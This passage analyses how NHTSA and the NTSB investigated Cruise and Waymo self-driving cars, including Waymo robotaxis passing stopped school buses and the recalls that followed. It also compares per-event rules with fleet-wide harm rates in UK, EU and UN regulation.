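NHTSA had also been investigating Cruise for the opposite error, unnecessary hard braking, since 12 December 2022. It opened the investigation after three crashes that injured two people, according to NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022). The investigation also covered cars that stopped and blocked the road, but none of the blockages that NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury.

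The table compares the two investigations, using the figures for hard braking from NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024).

| | Conflicts with pedestrians | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 16 October 2023 | 12 December 2022 |
| Closed | 14 January 2025 | 20 August 2024 |
| Events | 1,113 | 7,632 |
| Crashes | 5 | 10 |
| Crashes with injuries | 3 | 4 |
| Events per crash | about 223 | about 763 |
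| Recall | 950 vehicles, for behaviour after a collision | 1,194 vehicles, for unexpected braking |

The ratios do not show that closeness is three times as dangerous as braking, because the events are not equally serious. Braking can hurt people too. All four injury crashes in the braking investigation involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A designer who penalised Cruise's cars only for conflicts with pedestrians would have missed these injuries.

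The count of 7,632 works like an indicator cost. Cruise's software recorded an event when braking passed certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so an emergency stop for a child and a stop for a false alarm each counted once. A budget of zero would be dangerous because it would also forbid the stops that prevent collisions.

NHTSA did not require Cruise to eliminate unexpected braking before it closed its investigation. Cruise's recall of 9 August 2024 covered braking that could happen when the software wrongly predicted the path of somebody following closely or reacted to a danger that wasn't there. The update was meant to reduce the risk, and NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise* reported that the pedestrian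 investigation was still open at that point.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's robotaxis did not always stay stopped. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, one approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

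NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably occurred.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had video of many more illegal passes. By 20 November, its buses had recorded 19 by Waymo cars that school year, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). In one case, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

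Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two requirements. Its software is meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses, but also to keep the car still for a school bus that is loading. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a software release dated 20 August changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

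Waymo does not describe its software in terms of costs, but a cost function can fail in the same way. If it assigns a cost to both holding up a bus and passing its stop arm, a wrong prediction can give the illegal pass the lower cost. Waymo fixed the problem by updating its software so that it no longer puts moving out of the way ahead of staying stationary for a school bus with its signals on, which is in effect a strict order of priority.

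Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in these events. The company installed the update in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its safety board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It linked the fault to 12 citations for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

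### Illegal passes after the software update

The district thought the update had failed. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports five violations after a 5 November letter in which Waymo told the district that the software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved the old software, because the update took until 17 November to reach every car. The old software cannot explain later incidents, such as one on 1 December.

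Austin's school district demanded on 20 November that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had made further updates and could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law" (Austin ISD, 2025). In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

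By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, including some after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

One of the incidents had a different cause from the fault in the recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading students on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

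Reordering the software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer. A designer who wants zero violations has to treat the remote assistants as part of the system, for example by keeping the car still whenever an assistant's answer conflicts with the car's sensor data. This would cause more unnecessary waiting, but a car already stopped beside a bus can usually wait at little risk.

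On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reported that NHTSA closed its original investigation the same week and that the NTSB was still investigating.

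The recall query was still open at the start of December 2026, and NHTSA had not decided whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations miss some violations. For example, Waymo found the first event it linked to the fault through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

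### Planned violations and failures to reach zero

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because the software was designed to let them. Tesla could therefore end the planned violations by removing one function, and inspecting the software was enough to confirm that the tolerance existed, without counting how often cars failed to stop.

Waymo's violation budget for passing a loading school bus was effectively zero, but its cars still did it. To reach zero in practice, the company has to find and fix every cause. The causes found so far include a change in prediction method and an assistant's mistake. Each fix prevents one kind of failure, and only observation on the road can show whether others remain. As in Safety Gym, a claim of zero violations would need support from tens of thousands of encounters without a violation.

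The distinction is not clear-cut, because Waymo deliberately gave its cars an incentive to move out of a bus's way. It intended the trade-off but not this result. A regulator who looked only for deliberate violations would have found none in Waymo's design, but one who asked which requirement takes priority might have found the conflict before a prediction error exposed it.

The written conditions of Tesla's rolling-stop function made its tolerance easy to examine and debate. If Tesla had trained a policy with an expected-total budget, the cars might have rolled through the same junctions without any line of code permitting it, and a regulator would have had to infer the tolerance from the cars' behaviour.

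### Total harm or forbidden acts

Waymo defends its fleet partly by citing its overall rate of harm. TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* quotes a company statement that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By that measure, taking the cars off the road at school hours could make streets more dangerous if human drivers replaced them. Humans also pass school buses illegally, and Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers, according to School Transportation News.

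The district judges each act separately. A child crossing in front of a school bus relies on every driver to stop, and careful driving elsewhere doesn't protect that child. An average over all of Waymo's miles can hide the problem almost completely, because hardly any of those miles involve a stopped school bus. If the 19 violations in Austin and six that Atlanta's schools reported all fell within the same 13 weeks, they would amount to about one per million miles.

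A rate per encounter would be fairer to both sides, but it requires knowing how often the cars meet stopped buses. Twenty violations are 1% of 2,000 encounters but 0.01% of 200,000. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle. It also asked when a car may pass a stopped school bus at all, so investigators were examining both the rate and the rule. Their definition of a violation covered more than passing an extended stop arm, and included passing a bus that was preparing to load passengers or had nearly finished.

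Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus. Twenty passes are about 0.3% of 7,000. Assuming the two counts cover the same period, Waymo's cars passed stopped buses at a lower rate than other drivers only if they made up more than about 0.3% of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses in Austin.

Waymo has also pointed out that the violations caused no injuries, but this is weak evidence about the danger. If each of 25 violations had carried an 11% chance of injuring a child, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no injuries. Waymo's overall crash record draws on far more data, but it mostly covers other situations.

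Waymo does not rely on its crash rate alone. Vishay Nihalani, a product manager at the company, told ABC News that people should not expect perfection, but also that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars need to follow the rules, Good Morning America reported. Waymo and the district therefore disagree mainly about what the company should do until the violations stop. Waymo thinks it can keep driving while it reduces them, but the district wanted it to stay away from children travelling to and from school until it could rule out more violations.

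The district's case is strong for this violation. Waiting behind a stop arm delays a car by a few seconds and seldom endangers anyone, so a strict rule does not create other risks the way a ban on hard braking would. A demand for a guarantee is harder to justify, because testing cannot prove that a car will never fail. A limit on violations per encounter, with service suspended during school hours until Waymo met it, would have given both sides something to measure.

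Some driving near schools does not fit either test well, because a car could obey every traffic law and still be driving too fast for a crowded school entrance. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the children nearby and the time of day, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

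### Tests in UK, EU and UN rules

European and international rules combine fleet rates with duties that apply to each event. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel both safely and legally. It defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car that very rarely ran a red light could still pass. For safety, the Act refers to careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

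UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, is closer to a per-event duty. However low its crash rate, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must follow the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The words "foreseeable" and "preventable" allow for accidents that no careful driver would have avoided, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does with its assumptions about other road users.

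EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, uses both tests, requiring vehicles to comply with traffic rules and be free of unreasonable risk. Its indicative criterion for allowing a system on the market is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. The target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 was a hundred times stricter. The EU figure guides the approval of a system as a whole, so a manufacturer that meets it still has to make its cars obey the traffic rules.
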